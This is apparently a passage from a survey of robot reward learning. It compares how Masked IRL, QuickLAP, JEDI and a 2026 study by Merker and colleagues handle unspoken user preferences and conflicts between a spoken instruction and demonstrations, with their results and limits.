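Masked IRL assumes that anything irrelevant to the command is also irrelevant to the user. Suppose someone says "keep the cup upright" and steers around a laptop without mentioning it, because the risk of spilling coffee on it is obvious. A mask based on the literal command marks the laptop's position as irrelevant. The penalty then discourages the network from learning to avoid the laptop, even though the demonstrations clearly show this preference.

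One way to reduce this risk is to treat language as uncertain evidence. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for users who physically correct a robot while talking to it. It combines both signals in a probabilistic estimate of the reward, and reports over 70% lower error than methods that use physical corrections alone or combine the two signals by simpler rules. Masked IRL's yes-or-no masks cannot represent uncertainty, and Hwang and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

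Sometimes the instruction and the demonstration contradict each other. *JEDI* (2026) tests this with a policy that receives both an instruction and demonstrations. When the instruction didn't specify the order in which to handle the objects, the policy followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of runs. When the instruction specified the opposite order, the policy followed the instruction in 78.8% of runs. Prioritizing the instruction is a sensible default, but people sometimes misspeak. Masked IRL could not correct such a mistake, because its prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the original wording.

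Demonstrations can also be silent about something the user cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have paid too little attention to it. They describe the probability of a demonstration by

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

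where φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how carefully they demonstrate it. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. A θ of 5 with a β of 0.1 gives the same demonstrations as a θ of 0.1 with a β of 5, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two.

Their system first uses a language model to remove features that a typical person wouldn't care about, then looks for remaining features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. If the person now keeps well away from the laptop, the earlier variation was probably due to inattention.

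In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when people only watched the robot's current behaviour. The differences were small but statistically significant. The system also gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations, which may account for part of the gain.

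Merker and colleagues told the participants in advance what to care about, and the robot always named the right feature. The study is good evidence that a specific question helps people demonstrate something they would otherwise neglect. It doesn't show that the robot can work out what to ask a user whose preferences nobody has written down. If the language model removes an unusual preference at the start, the robot will never ask about it.
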